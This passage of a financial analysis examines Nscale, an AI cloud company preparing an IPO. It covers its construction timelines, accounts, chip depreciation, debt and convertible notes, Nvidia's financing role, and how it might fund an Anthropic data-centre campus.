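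The best evidence of how quickly such sites can be built comes from other companies. Crusoe, an American builder of AI data centres, started work in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024 and had the first two buildings running for Oracle and OpenAI by September 2025, about 15 months later. Another developer had already arranged the grid power there. Elon Musk's xAI opened its first large cluster in Memphis in 2024 after about four months, by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines while it waited for grid power. Both cases suggest that construction can be very fast once power is available, and they make Nscale's schedule for Monarch look less extreme, though Crusoe's first two buildings needed only about 200 MW.

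CoreWeave instead grew mostly by leasing data centres from other companies. It reached 590 MW this way, far more than Nscale has running, so a neocloud can expand quickly without owning its sites. But a neocloud that leases depends on its landlords. The Wall Street Journal traced part of CoreWeave's delay in late 2025 to a site in Denton, Texas, that the data centre company Core Scientific was building for it.

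CoreWeave had tried to buy Core Scientific that summer. The purchase would have given it about 1.3 GW of power and removed more than $10 billion of future lease costs, according to Sacra's *Securing 1.2 GW Power Capacity*. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer in October 2025. CoreWeave evidently saw value in owning sites, but it wanted ones that already had power, and saving on rent was at least as good a reason for the purchase as speed.

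So far, Nscale has done better by leasing than by building its own data centres. Nearly all its running chips are in other companies' buildings, and Sines, the large project that has kept closest to schedule, also uses another company's building. At Loughton, Nscale had its own project and planning permission but no power, so controlling the land didn't help. At Narvik it had both land and power but still had problems with construction and cooling.

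Monarch is the first real test of Nscale's argument, because it is the only large site where Nscale will produce the electricity itself. Even if the first building opened a year late, in mid-2029, that would be little more than three years after the purchase, which is less than the usual American wait for a grid connection alone. The argument is sound to that extent, but Anthropic's deadlines depend on the dates Nscale has promised, and being faster than the grid won't help if Nscale misses those dates.

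Postponing the IPO gives investors more time to check on construction. By March 2027 the pipeline should be finished, about 500 of the 864 engines should have arrived, and the first building should be visible above ground.

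## Reading the accounts

Nscale's revenue rose from $19.1 million in 2024 to $33.0 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it reached $140.6 million, up from $10.4 million a year earlier, while the net loss grew from $368.9 million to $1.02 billion. *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge* (Holloway, 2026) leads with the growth rate, which is correct but mostly reflects how little Nscale had running in early 2025.

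### The November figures

In its November amendment, Nscale estimated revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion. These figures cover the nine months to 30 September, as EconoTimes reports, but a news summary listed on Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock* (2026) wrongly gives them as third-quarter figures. Subtracting the first-half figures gives those for the third quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
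|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $10.4 million | $368.9 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $10.9 million | $64.4 million |
| First half of 2026 | $140.6 million | $1,020.1 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $166.9 million | $671.8 million |

Third-quarter revenue was about 60% higher than second-quarter revenue, and the next accounts should show another large rise. Nscale's active contracts grew by $3.8 billion during the autumn, which would add about $190 million to quarterly revenue if the added contracts run for five years. Quarterly revenue should then reach roughly $350 million once the new machines have run for a full quarter. If the accounts published before a March listing show much less, the machines started later than the contract figures suggest, or customers are paying less for them.

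The company has also become less dependent on one customer. EconoTimes reports that Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025. That customer is probably Microsoft, because its share of revenue, about $73 million, is close to what Microsoft's 12,600 chips at Sines would earn in a quarter. The other customers together paid about $67 million, compared with $9 million in all of 2025.

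### What the loss consists of

The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of the business, including depreciation and share-based pay, exceed revenue. The net loss also includes interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. Comparing the two losses in the November amendment therefore shows roughly how much of the net loss came from operations and how much from these other items.

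| Nine months to 30 September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $21.3 million | $307.5 million |
| Operating costs | $88.9 million | $1,145.0 million |
| Operating loss | $67.6 million | $837.5 million |
| Net cost below the operating line | $365.7 million | $854.4 million |
| Net loss | $433.3 million | $1,691.9 million |

About half of the 2026 loss came from running and expanding the business. That half matters more to a share buyer because it is more likely to continue after the IPO.

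Running costs alone exceeded revenue in the first half of 2026. Rijo gives the cost of revenue before depreciation as $189.6 million, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, up from 75 cents a year earlier. For a company like Nscale, this cost consists mainly of rent, electricity and upkeep, nearly all of which must eventually be paid in cash. The timing of new sites probably explains much of the increase. A tenant starts recording rent when the landlord hands over the space, which can be months before a customer accepts the machines. The ratio should improve as the sites fill up, but it would have to fall much further to match Nscale's illustrative long-term figures, which assume that running costs will take only about a quarter of revenue.

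Product and technology cost another $51.3 million in the half-year, up from $7.9 million. Most of this is probably salaries.

Depreciation, which spreads the cost of the chips over the years in which Nscale uses them, must have been fairly small so far. Nscale had about 25,000 chips in operation at the end of August. On the rough assumption that each cost $50,000, including its server and network, the total was $1.25 billion. Spread over four years, that would be about $230 million for nine months, and the actual figure would be lower because many of the chips came into use during the year. Buildings and acquired businesses may add something, but depreciation on the chips is probably no more than a fifth of operating costs.

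That leaves several hundred million dollars unexplained. Nscale's payroll grew quickly, but even 700 employees at $250,000 a year would cost only about $130 million in nine months. Share-based pay is the most likely explanation for much of the rest, along with advisers' fees for acquisitions. When a company gives employees shares or options, it records their estimated value as a cost over the years in which the employees earn them. This uses no cash, but it reduces the existing owners' percentage of the company.

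Companies record the cost of some share awards only once they have listed, and the accumulated amount then appears all at once. Snap lost $2.2 billion in the quarter of its 2017 IPO, and about $2 billion of that was share-based pay. If Nscale has awards of this kind, its first quarterly report as a listed company will look alarming for the same reason.

Interest explains little of the $854 million below the operating line. Nscale's debt was only $137.4 million at the end of June. Even if it had owed $5.5 billion at 10% throughout the third quarter, interest for the nine months would have been about $145 million. At least $700 million must have another cause, by far the most likely being a change in the value of financial instruments.

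In an invented example of such a change, an investor pays $100 million for a note that will turn into 10% of a company worth $1 billion. The company's value then rises to $4 billion, so the promised shares are worth $400 million. Under the accounting rules for many such instruments, the company must record the extra $300 million as a loss, even though it has paid out no money. When the note turns into shares, the debt disappears and these losses stop.

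Nscale's value more than quadrupled between September 2025 and March 2026, while it still owed shares to Aker and to investors who had paid in advance under earlier agreements. Losses of this type grow when a company does well. If Nscale's expected IPO price falls, it could report a gain on its convertible notes in the same quarter, but that gain would not mean the business had improved. The losses do reflect a real cost to the older owners, who have in effect promised shares at prices that now look low.

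These estimates suggest that about half a billion dollars of the nine-month loss, or roughly a third, was cash spending, though the figure could be off by a couple of hundred million either way. It also leaves out the largest payments. When Nscale buys $1 billion of chips, the whole sum leaves its bank account, but the cost is added to the loss gradually over the following years, as depreciation.

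### How long the chips last

Depreciation will grow quickly as Nscale installs hundreds of thousands of chips, so the assumed life of a chip will have a large effect on reported profit. In the table below, a company buys $1 billion of GPUs and writes their value down to zero in equal yearly amounts. As in the earlier cluster example, a customer pays $300 million a year and running costs are $50 million a year.

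| Assumed life | Depreciation per year | Profit per year before interest | Remaining book value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $250 million | Zero | $250 million |
| 5 years | $200 million | $50 million | $400 million |
| 6 years | $167 million | $83 million | $500 million |

The company pays the same $1 billion and collects the same rent in every row. A longer assumed life moves profit into the early years. With a four-year life and a five-year contract, the company makes no profit for four years and $250 million in the fifth. With a six-year life, it still has $167 million to write off after the contract ends, and it makes a loss in the sixth year unless somebody else rents the chips.

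The last column shows the danger of overestimating how long the chips will last. If the customer leaves after three years and the chips are worth only $200 million, the company has to record a loss of $50 million if it assumed a four-year life, but $300 million if it assumed six. A lender who relied on the book value would then discover that the security for the loan was worth much less than it seemed.

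Companies depreciate similar machines over different periods. In 2025 CoreWeave used six years and Nebius four. That year Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half.

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay useful for only two or three years. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The main argument for a short life is that Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year, and each does more work per unit of electricity. At a site with limited power, an old chip can be worth replacing while it still works, because a new one would earn more from the same megawatt.

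CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that the company's A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, were fully booked, and that it had rented a batch of newer H100 chips to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Owners can also move old chips from training new models to running finished ones, which is often less demanding. Both sides had a financial interest, since Burry was betting against Nvidia's shares and CoreWeave's profits depend on the six-year assumption. But Intrator's figures came from actual rentals, and the shortage of computing power in 2026 supports the argument for a longer chip life, at least for now.

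The best guide to a reasonable depreciation period for Nscale's chips is the length of the customer's contract. Nscale's contracts last 5.7 years on average, and Microsoft has to keep paying the agreed rent even if faster chips come out. Five years is therefore reasonable for chips on a five-year Microsoft contract, while six would assume a renewal or a second customer. For Anthropic's six-year contract, six years would be defensible only if Anthropic stays to the end. An investor can compare the period in the accounting notes with these contract lengths, and recalculate Nscale's profit using four years to see how much it depends on the period chosen.

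### Cash, debt and promises to pay

Nscale had $3.58 billion in cash and $5.52 billion of debt on 30 September. Dina gives its debt at the end of 2025 as $78.9 million. Almost all of the debt came in a single quarter, when Nscale closed loans for two American sites and issued the first of its convertible notes. At an assumed 8%, interest on that debt would be about $440 million a year, well above Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Some of that interest will not appear in the income statement at first, because companies add interest on money borrowed for construction to the cost of the building. The convertible notes would stop counting as debt once they were converted into shares.

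Nscale's $3.58 billion in cash would cover more than three years of operating losses at about $93 million a month, but it looks small compared with the company's building plans. Nscale needs at least another $30 billion for the Anthropic campus. If it spent that evenly from October 2026 to the middle of 2028, it would spend about $1.4 billion a month, and its cash would last less than three months. Some of the cash probably comes from loans that Nscale can spend only on particular projects, so even less may be available for the campus.

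Nscale's debt figure also leaves out many payments it has promised to make. In December 2025 the data centre company WhiteFiber announced that Nscale would rent 40 MW from it in North Carolina for about $865 million over ten years, according to a notice listed on Stock Analysis. Companies usually report such leases separately from their loans. This one costs about $86 million a year and lasts much longer than Nscale's average customer contract, so Nscale will probably have to find a second customer for the space or pay rent on empty space. Nscale must also pay for its part of the infrastructure at Sines and for Anyscale, though it may pay for Anyscale partly in shares.

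When reading the notes to the accounts, an investor should separate commitments Nscale can cancel from those it cannot. A chip order that Nscale can cancel for a small fee matters much less than a ten-year lease. The dates also matter, because a company that owes less in total than its customers have promised to pay can still run out of money if its own bills come due first.

### How far to trust the figures

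KPMG audited the accounts for 2024 and 2025, but it has neither audited nor reviewed the nine-month estimates. Nscale warned, as companies routinely do, that it had not finished closing its books and that the final figures could differ materially. Still, the amendment came 43 days after the end of the quarter, two days short of the 45 that a newly listed American company normally has to file its complete quarterly report.

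Young companies often disclose a "material weakness" in their financial controls, a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. A company can have such a weakness even if nobody has found an error. Typical causes are too few experienced accountants or too many people with access to the accounting system. CoreWeave disclosed material weaknesses before its IPO in 2025.

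Errors are more likely at Nscale than at most companies of its size. In 2026 it reorganised its group, bought businesses, issued complicated notes and multiplied its revenue while preparing to list. The value of the notes and the timing of customer payments require judgement, and an error in either could change the reported loss by tens of millions of dollars. KPMG does not yet have to give an opinion on the company's controls, so investors have to rely mainly on the company's own assessment.

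### Why Nscale now needs more money

Nscale had earlier expected its resources to last at least twelve months. In the November amendment it wrote, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth." Dobler (2026) reports in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* that, according to the prospectus, Nscale needs further financing for 2027.

Planned spending must have risen by more than the cash Nscale raised. A week after the September filing, Nscale (2026) announced $3.36 billion of convertible notes, and it received most of that money at once. According to a Wall Street Journal summary on Stock Analysis, Nscale needed financing because its short-term spending forecasts had increased significantly. Timing may also have contributed. Twelve months from November 2026 include two more months of late 2027, when Nscale should be paying for buildings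 and chips that Anthropic expects in the first half of 2028.

American accounting rules require a company to disclose "substantial doubt" about its survival if it may be unable to pay its debts within a year of publishing its accounts. Needing more money is less serious, because a company that needs billions to carry out its plans can still pay its existing bills by building less. For Nscale, however, building less could mean losing Anthropic, whose contract allows it to leave if the financing fails. Nscale can postpone spending on the two Monarch buildings without tenants much more safely than spending on the first building.

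金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026) reported on 23 November that Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, had told staff by email that the company would hire only for key positions in the coming months. He also announced cuts to non-essential spending. Nscale had grown from about 300 employees at the start of the year to about 1,100. According to one of the report's two unnamed sources, the slowdown mainly affects back-office staff and spares jobs in data centre construction.

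The savings will hardly affect the financing gap. Leaving 200 posts empty at $200,000 each would save $40 million a year, about 0.1% of the cost of the Anthropic campus. 金融界 describes the measures as part of the preparation for the IPO. That is plausible, because a company that has nearly quadrupled its staff in a year probably has some duplication to remove. Sparing construction jobs was sensible. But the back office normally includes the accountants, and Nscale should treat their jobs as key positions because it will need them to finish its 2026 accounts in time for a March listing.

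Payne has said that Nscale can stay private, which is compatible with the November statement because a private company can also raise additional capital. Nscale sold its convertible notes and closed its largest loans without a listing, and its cash should cover ordinary operating losses well beyond March. It may find it harder to stay private and also build everything it has promised. If lenders wanted the owners to provide a fifth of the $30 billion for the Anthropic campus, Nscale would need $6 billion of equity, roughly as much as it has raised from all its sales of shares and convertible notes. Private investors might provide that, but they would know that Nscale had few alternatives and could ask for a low price. Payne's statement is therefore credible for the few months of the postponement, but much less so for the whole time it will take to build Monarch.

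## Raising the money to build

Nscale raised about $11 billion between February and September 2026 without listing, and only about a seventh of it came from selling shares. The rest came from loans and credit lines, plus notes that should turn into shares at the IPO. The terms of each matter to share buyers because shareholders get money only after every lender has been paid.

### The order of repayment

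The lenders with the best protection lend to a single project. To borrow the money, Nscale sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists only for that project. According to Nscale, the one for the Texas site is called Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC. An SPV normally owns the chips and the right to the customer's rent, and pledges both to the lenders.

Most of Nscale's project loans are delayed-draw term loans, which the borrower agrees in advance and draws in stages. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cluster costs $1 billion and lenders agree to provide 80% of it. The project company receives nothing at signing. When the first tenth of the machines arrives, it shows the lenders the invoices, receives $80 million and adds $20 million from the parent company. It pays interest only on the money it has drawn, plus a small fee on the undrawn amount. The customer's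 rent goes into an account that the lenders control. It covers running costs first, then interest and repayments, and the parent company gets what is left. If the rent falls short, the lenders can stop payments to the parent and eventually take the chips and rent them to someone else.

The next layer is lending to the company as a whole. These lenders rely on whatever money the projects pass up to the parent company, and often take security over its other assets. Holders of unsecured notes are paid after them, and shareholders are paid last.

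The invented example below shows how much this order matters. A failed group owes $1.2 billion on a project loan, $300 million on a secured bank line and $500 million on unsecured notes. It owns the project and $200 million of other assets, and the project lenders have no claim on the parent company.

| Creditor | Project sells for $1.5 billion | Project sells for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Project lenders, owed $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1 billion |
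| Banks, owed $300 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Noteholders, owed $500 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| Shareholders | Nothing | Nothing |

If the project loses a third of its value, the project lenders lose a sixth of their money and the noteholders lose everything they would have received from it. Project lenders can therefore accept a lower interest rate. Every secured loan Nscale signs gives another lender a claim ahead of its noteholders and shareholders.

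### From chip loans to convertible notes

| Date (2026) | Amount | Form | Main providers or arrangers | Purpose or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $1.4 billion | Delayed-draw term loan | PIMCO, Blue Owl, LuminArx | Secured on GPUs in four European countries |
| 9 March | $2 billion | Series C shares, at a valuation of $14.6 billion | Aker, 8090 Industries | No security |
| 11 May | $790 million | Term loan and revolving credit | ABN AMRO, DNB, Eksfin, Nordea, SEB | Narvik data centre |
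| 7 July | $900 million | Revolving credit | Twelve banks | General building programme |
| 31 August | $1.85 billion | Delayed-draw term loan | JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs | Secured; chips and equipment in Ward County, Texas |
| 31 August | $1.2 billion | Delayed-draw term loan | JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs | Secured; chips and site works in Madison, North Carolina |
| 25 September | $3.36 billion | Convertible loan notes | Third Point, Nvidia | Unsecured |

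These add up to $11.5 billion. The Series C includes the $433 million that investors had already paid in 2025, so the new money comes to about $11.1 billion.

Investment funds, rather than banks, led the February loan. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* calls it one of the largest loans of this kind for AI hardware in Europe, and reports that it pays for GPUs linked to contracts Nscale had already signed. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026) also names the funds Stonepeak and Neuberger as lenders. Latham acted for the lenders and Goldman on this loan, and now acts for Nscale on the IPO. Pratty's *Nvidia-backed Nscale secures $1.4bn chip loan* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's xAI had borrowed in a similar way to buy Nvidia chips.

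The loan covers sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain. Nscale can borrow it in stages, which has proved useful since it lost its customer at Loughton. If part of the loan was for Loughton, Nscale has probably not borrowed that part, so the lenders are not left with 23,000 chips that nobody has agreed to rent. Nscale had used very little of the loan by the end of June, when its total debt was $137.4 million.

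Nscale says its Series C investors include the trading firms and hedge funds Citadel, Jane Street and Point72, as well as the suppliers Dell, Lenovo, Nokia and Nvidia.

The Narvik loan came a month after Microsoft took over the capacity once meant for OpenAI. Tech.eu's *Nscale secures $790M financing to underscore commitment to Norway data centre* (2026) names Microsoft as the customer. The change of tenant must have reassured the lenders, which include Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export credit agency. The financing consists of a $725 million term loan and a $65 million revolving facility (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

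The agreement also has an uncommitted "accordion", which lets Nscale ask to borrow up to another $790 million without renegotiating the terms. The lenders can still refuse, so this does not count as money raised. Nscale (2026) intends to use it for a further 115 MW at Narvik. That is about $6.9 million per MW, which might pay for buildings, power and cooling but not for the chips as well.

In July twelve banks gave Nscale a revolving credit facility, which lets the company borrow, repay and borrow again, like an overdraft. The banks did not disclose the interest rate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*, calls the list of banks "arguably the real signal", because such groups usually lend to established companies. But the signal is weakened by the banks' other interests in Nscale, since at least six of the twelve, including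 JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, later appeared as underwriters of the IPO. A bank could reasonably commit $75 million, the average share of the facility, in the hope of earning fees from a company that will need to borrow for years.

Both August loans received investment-grade ratings. Nscale lost more than $1 billion in six months, so the rating agencies must have relied mostly on the customers' obligation to pay and on the loans' collateral. The customer for the Texas project is Microsoft. The ratings are good evidence that the two projects can repay their loans, but little evidence of the company's overall financial health.

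The two loans differ greatly in size per megawatt. The Madison loan provides $30 million per MW, while the Ward County loan, for about 275 MW of computing equipment, provides only $6.7 million per MW. The 104,000 chips that Nscale planned to install in Ward County for Microsoft would cost about $5.2 billion, assuming $50,000 each including servers and network. That is nearly three times the loan. The rest has to come from Nscale's own cash, other lenders or advance payments by Microsoft. Investors would need to know which, because if it is Nscale's own cash, the company will be spending money in Texas that it needs for Monarch.

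By the end of September, Nscale had drawn roughly half of the $6.1 billion in loans that lenders had committed in 2026. Its debt was $5.52 billion, of which about $2.36 billion should be convertible notes, if the accounts show them at the amount investors paid. The remaining $3.2 billion or so would be drawn loans. Most of the undrawn $3 billion is tied to particular sites, so Nscale cannot freely spend it in West Virginia.

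### How the notes turn into shares

Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks* (2026) reported in early September that Nscale wanted up to $1.5 billion from convertible notes and about $2 billion from Nvidia. The notes would convert into shares at a double-digit discount to the IPO price, with a valuation cap of up to $30 billion.

The final terms followed this outline. *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the notes convert when the listing completes, at a double-digit percentage discount to the IPO price. The conversion price is fixed for valuations above $30 billion. Third Point, an American hedge fund, was joined by investors including Apollo, Citadel, Hudson Bay Capital, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and 8090 Industries. Nvidia receives non-voting shares.

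Suppose the discount is 15%, Nscale has 1 billion shares before the IPO, and it sells $3 billion of new ones. If the IPO price is $35, the existing shares are worth $35 billion. The noteholders pay 85% of that price, or $29.75 a share, so their $3.36 billion converts into 113 million shares. At the IPO price those shares are worth $3.95 billion, a gain of about $590 million before trading starts.

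The table shows the same calculation for three IPO values. The calculations assume the cap has its usual meaning, so that noteholders never pay more than a price that values the existing shares at $30 billion, and they exclude any interest on the notes.

| Value of existing shares in the IPO | Noteholders pay per share | Shares they get | Worth at the IPO price | Their stake after the IPO | Older owners' stake |
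|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $30.00 | 112 million | $4.48 billion | 9.4% | 84.2% |
| $35 billion | $29.75 | 113 million | $3.95 billion | 9.4% | 83.4% |
| $17 billion | $14.45 | 233 million | $3.95 billion | 16.5% | 71.0% |

At $40 billion, the cap lowers the noteholders' price from $34 a share to $30, which raises their gain to $1.12 billion. At $35 billion, the cap makes no difference, because the discount alone brings the price just below $30.

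Stanciuc's wording also fits terms that are better for the noteholders. If the conversion price stops rising once the IPO value itself passes $30 billion, it stays at 85% of $30, or $25.50 a share. The notes would then convert into 132 million shares, worth $4.6 billion in a $35 billion IPO and $5.3 billion in a $40 billion one. Stanciuc wrote that nobody had explained whom the gap between the $30 billion cap and the reported $35 billion target favors. On either reading, it can only help the noteholders, at the expense of existing shareholders.

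A low IPO price reduces both the value of each existing share and the existing shareholders' stake in the company. In the $17 billion case, which is close to what investors reportedly suggested, Nscale has to issue more than twice as many shares to the noteholders and twice as many to the public, so the existing shareholders' stake falls from 83% to 71%. The noteholders still get shares worth $3.95 billion, and they take the same risk as other shareholders only once the IPO price is fixed.

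This gives the noteholders a different interest from Payne and Aker in the timing of the IPO. A gain of 18% in three months is much better than the same gain in a year, and below the cap the gain doesn't depend on the IPO price. Noteholders who plan to sell soon after listing should therefore prefer an early IPO at a low price to a late one at a better price. The earlier shareholders have good reason to wait, as long as the company has enough money to do so.

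If no IPO takes place, the notes remain debt. Repaying $3.36 billion would take nearly all of Nscale's $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September, and the noteholders would be repaid after the secured lenders. Notes of this kind usually have a repayment date, and often an alternative to repayment, such as converting into shares at a set value in the next private round. Some also give investors a larger discount the longer they wait. Buyers of the shares can check these terms and the interest rate in the prospectus. Nscale would be under much more pressure to list in a poor market if the notes were due in 2027 than if they were due in 2030.

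### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and noteholder

Nvidia sells chips to Nscale. According to 杨, it also owns more than 5% of the company in non-voting shares, through warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) that it received in the Series B. In September, Nvidia also became Nscale's largest noteholder.

Under the subscription agreement of 15 September, Nscale would issue $2.1 billion of notes to investors and another $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia, with the Nvidia part to be completed on 16 November. The investor part then grew to $2.36 billion. The first filing had disclosed only $1 billion from Nvidia, but the November amendment showed that Nvidia had committed $2 billion in total, as Dina reports from Bloomberg. The other $1 billion was presumably in the investor part from the start.

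In early September, The Next Web reported that Nscale was seeking $2 billion from Nvidia and $1.5 billion from other investors. Nvidia committed the full amount, while the others put in about $1.36 billion, roughly $140 million short of the target. Third Point led the round, but Nvidia provided 60% of the money.

Nvidia was due to pay its second billion on 16 November, but there is no public confirmation that it did. The amended prospectus came out four days earlier, and neither company appears to have announced the payment by early December. Nvidia probably paid, since it had signed a commitment and could easily afford it, and companies seldom announce that an agreed payment has arrived. Nscale's next accounts should show whether it did.

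Nvidia's future support is less certain. Jensen Huang, who had run the company for 33 years, resigned as chief executive on the day of Nscale's amendment. Dina cites a report by The Information that investors and founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals, and that deals at Nscale and Firmus, another AI cloud company, depend on Nvidia keeping up its pace of investment.

If both $1 billion investments convert on the terms in the example above, Nvidia gets another 5.6% of Nscale in an IPO that values the company at $35 billion, or 9.8% at $17 billion. These shares won't give Nvidia votes, but Nscale can hardly ignore Nvidia's wishes when it needs chips. Nvidia has not promised Nscale early deliveries or good prices in return.

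Critics call this kind of arrangement circular finance. Nvidia gives Nscale $2 billion, Nscale spends it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports $2 billion of sales. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its sales as gross profit, so it spends only about $500 million making the chips and gets notes worth more than $2 billion at the IPO price. On these terms Nvidia can afford to invest in a customer that no independent investor would back, and both companies then look more successful than they are. The Nscale deal follows a pattern. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia holds about $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips. In the same month as the Nscale deal, Nvidia also bought non-voting shares in the energy developer SB Energy at 90% of the IPO price.

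Suppliers take a risk when they finance their customers. Lucent, an American maker of telephone network equipment, had committed about $8 billion to such financing by 2000. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, a young telephone company. When Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both the loans and the future orders.

The defence is that suppliers have long financed their customers. Car makers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers have helped airlines pay for planes. A supplier often knows better than a bank what the equipment is worth and who else could use it. Nvidia's notes also convert into shares if Nscale completes its IPO, which would leave Nscale without that debt to repay in a bad year, whereas Winstar had to repay Lucent regardless. The $2 billion is also a small part of what Nscale has to spend on chips, so someone other than Nvidia has to pay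 for most of them.

The two sides disagree mainly about where Nscale's customers get the money to pay it. If they pay out of their own earnings, demand for the chips is real and Nvidia has only brought the purchase forward. Microsoft clearly does this. Anthropic is less clear, because Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it, but that is much less than Anthropic now earns in a quarter. Winstar had few customers that paid from their own earnings. Ordinary supplier finance is therefore the better comparison for most of Nscale's contracts, though not for those with customers like the robot maker Figure, which has to pay from money it raises and in which Nscale is investing.

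The critics are right that Nvidia's money is weak evidence of what the shares are worth. The investments by Third Point and the other outside investors are better evidence, and those investors insisted on a discount and a cap. The critics also have a point about risk, because a fall in demand for AI would reduce Nscale's income and Nvidia's profits at the same time, and Nvidia might stop investing just when Nscale needed it most.

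### Thirty billion dollars for one campus

Nscale must raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity for the Anthropic campus. That is about four years of gross revenue from the contract and nearly three times the total Nscale raised in 2026.

Nscale could fund only a small part of this itself. Its cash at the end of September, the second $1 billion from Nvidia and $3 billion from an IPO come to about $7.6 billion, or $4.6 billion without the IPO. Nscale cannot spend all of that on this one campus, because it also has to cover operating losses and pay for its projects in Texas and Portugal.

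Lenders would have to provide the rest, and the rent limits how much they will lend. The Anthropic contract might leave about $33.5 billion after running costs, or $5.6 billion a year. If lenders want $1.25 of this income for every dollar the project owes them each year, to leave a margin for a bad year, interest and principal payments cannot exceed about $4.5 billion a year. The table shows how large a loan this supports if Nscale repays it in equal yearly payments over the contract's six years.

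| Interest rate | Largest loan | Money needed from the owners | Interest over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $22.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 8% | $20.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 10% | $19.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 12% | $18.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $8.4 billion |

In every row, the owners have to put in more than $7.6 billion. Even a fully successful IPO would leave Nscale about $400 million short at 6% and $3 billion short at 10%. Without the IPO, it would be between $3.4 billion and $7 billion short. Interest during construction would add to the shortfall. If Nscale drew $20 billion evenly over 18 months at 8%, it would owe about $1.2 billion in interest before Anthropic paid its first full month's rent.

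In each case the rent also leaves the owners about $6.7 billion over the six years, which is less than they put in. When the contract ends, they would be $1.3 billion short at 6% and $3.8 billion short at 10%. Someone who thinks the buildings, power plant and used chips will be worth $8 billion in 2034 can still regard Monarch as a good investment.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and lenders may offer more generous terms for the buildings. A power plant can run for decades, so a lender might accept 15 years for that part of the loan and rely on a later tenant to repay it. That would lower the yearly payments and could allow a larger loan. However, $30 billion is a minimum, and higher construction costs would make the project harder to finance.

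### What a listing would do for borrowing

The main argument for listing is therefore that the $3 billion would let Nscale borrow more. If lenders provide two dollars for every dollar of the owners' money, roughly the proportion in the 8% row, $3 billion of new shares would support about $6 billion of loans. Eastmoney's sources say the IPO would also give Nscale access to broader debt markets.

A listing might help Nscale borrow. Pension funds and insurers that don't lend to private companies can buy the bonds of a listed one, because they can read its quarterly reports and sell the bonds if they change their minds. Lenders can also see from the share price each day what other investors think the company is worth after its debts. And a listed company can sell convertible bonds, which pay low interest because the buyers hope to profit from a rise in the shares.

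More buyers should mean a lower interest rate, and the table shows how much more Nscale could then borrow against the same rent. If a listing cut the rate on the Anthropic loan from 10% to 8%, Nscale could borrow about $1.2 billion more and would need that much less from its owners. A cut to 6% would raise that to $2.5 billion, almost as much as the IPO would raise. But the rate on a project loan depends mainly on the project, and Nscale already has investment-grade ratings in Texas and North Carolina as a private company. A cut of one or two percentage points is therefore more plausible than four.

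CoreWeave's experience partly supports the argument. In 2023, while still private, it paid 9.6 percentage points above the benchmark rate on its first large chip loan. In July 2025, four months after its IPO, it paid 4 points above the benchmark on a similar loan. The listing can explain only part of this fall, because by then lenders had also seen CoreWeave run large clusters and collect rent from customers. The listing mattered more for its unsecured debt. CoreWeave sold $2 billion of ordinary bonds within two months of its IPO, though at an interest rate of 9.25%. At that rate, Nscale would pay $463 million a year in interest on $5 billion. That is only about 8% of what the Anthropic contract might leave after running costs, but about two fifths of what would remain after payments on the project loan as well.

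Even a listed company may be unable to sell bonds when it needs money. *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), from the investment newsletter Second Order by TKN, reports that Nebius, which trades on Nasdaq, took a 364-day loan from Citi in October while buyers of riskier bonds waited for the American midterm elections. Such a bridge loan covers the time until a company can get longer-term money. The newsletter says AI clouds generally borrow for short periods and against their hardware, and it considers getting the long-term loan that repays the bridge the difficult step. Nscale would take the same risk if it started building Monarch with short loans and counted on a March IPO to replace them.

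Very large projects can also raise money without a listing if a financially strong company promises to pay. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, and PIMCO bought most of the bonds. Both firms also led Nscale's February loan, so Nscale already deals with lenders who can handle this amount. But in Louisiana they lent against promises from Meta, which has made large profits for years. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, and its contract with Nscale lets it leave if the campus is late.

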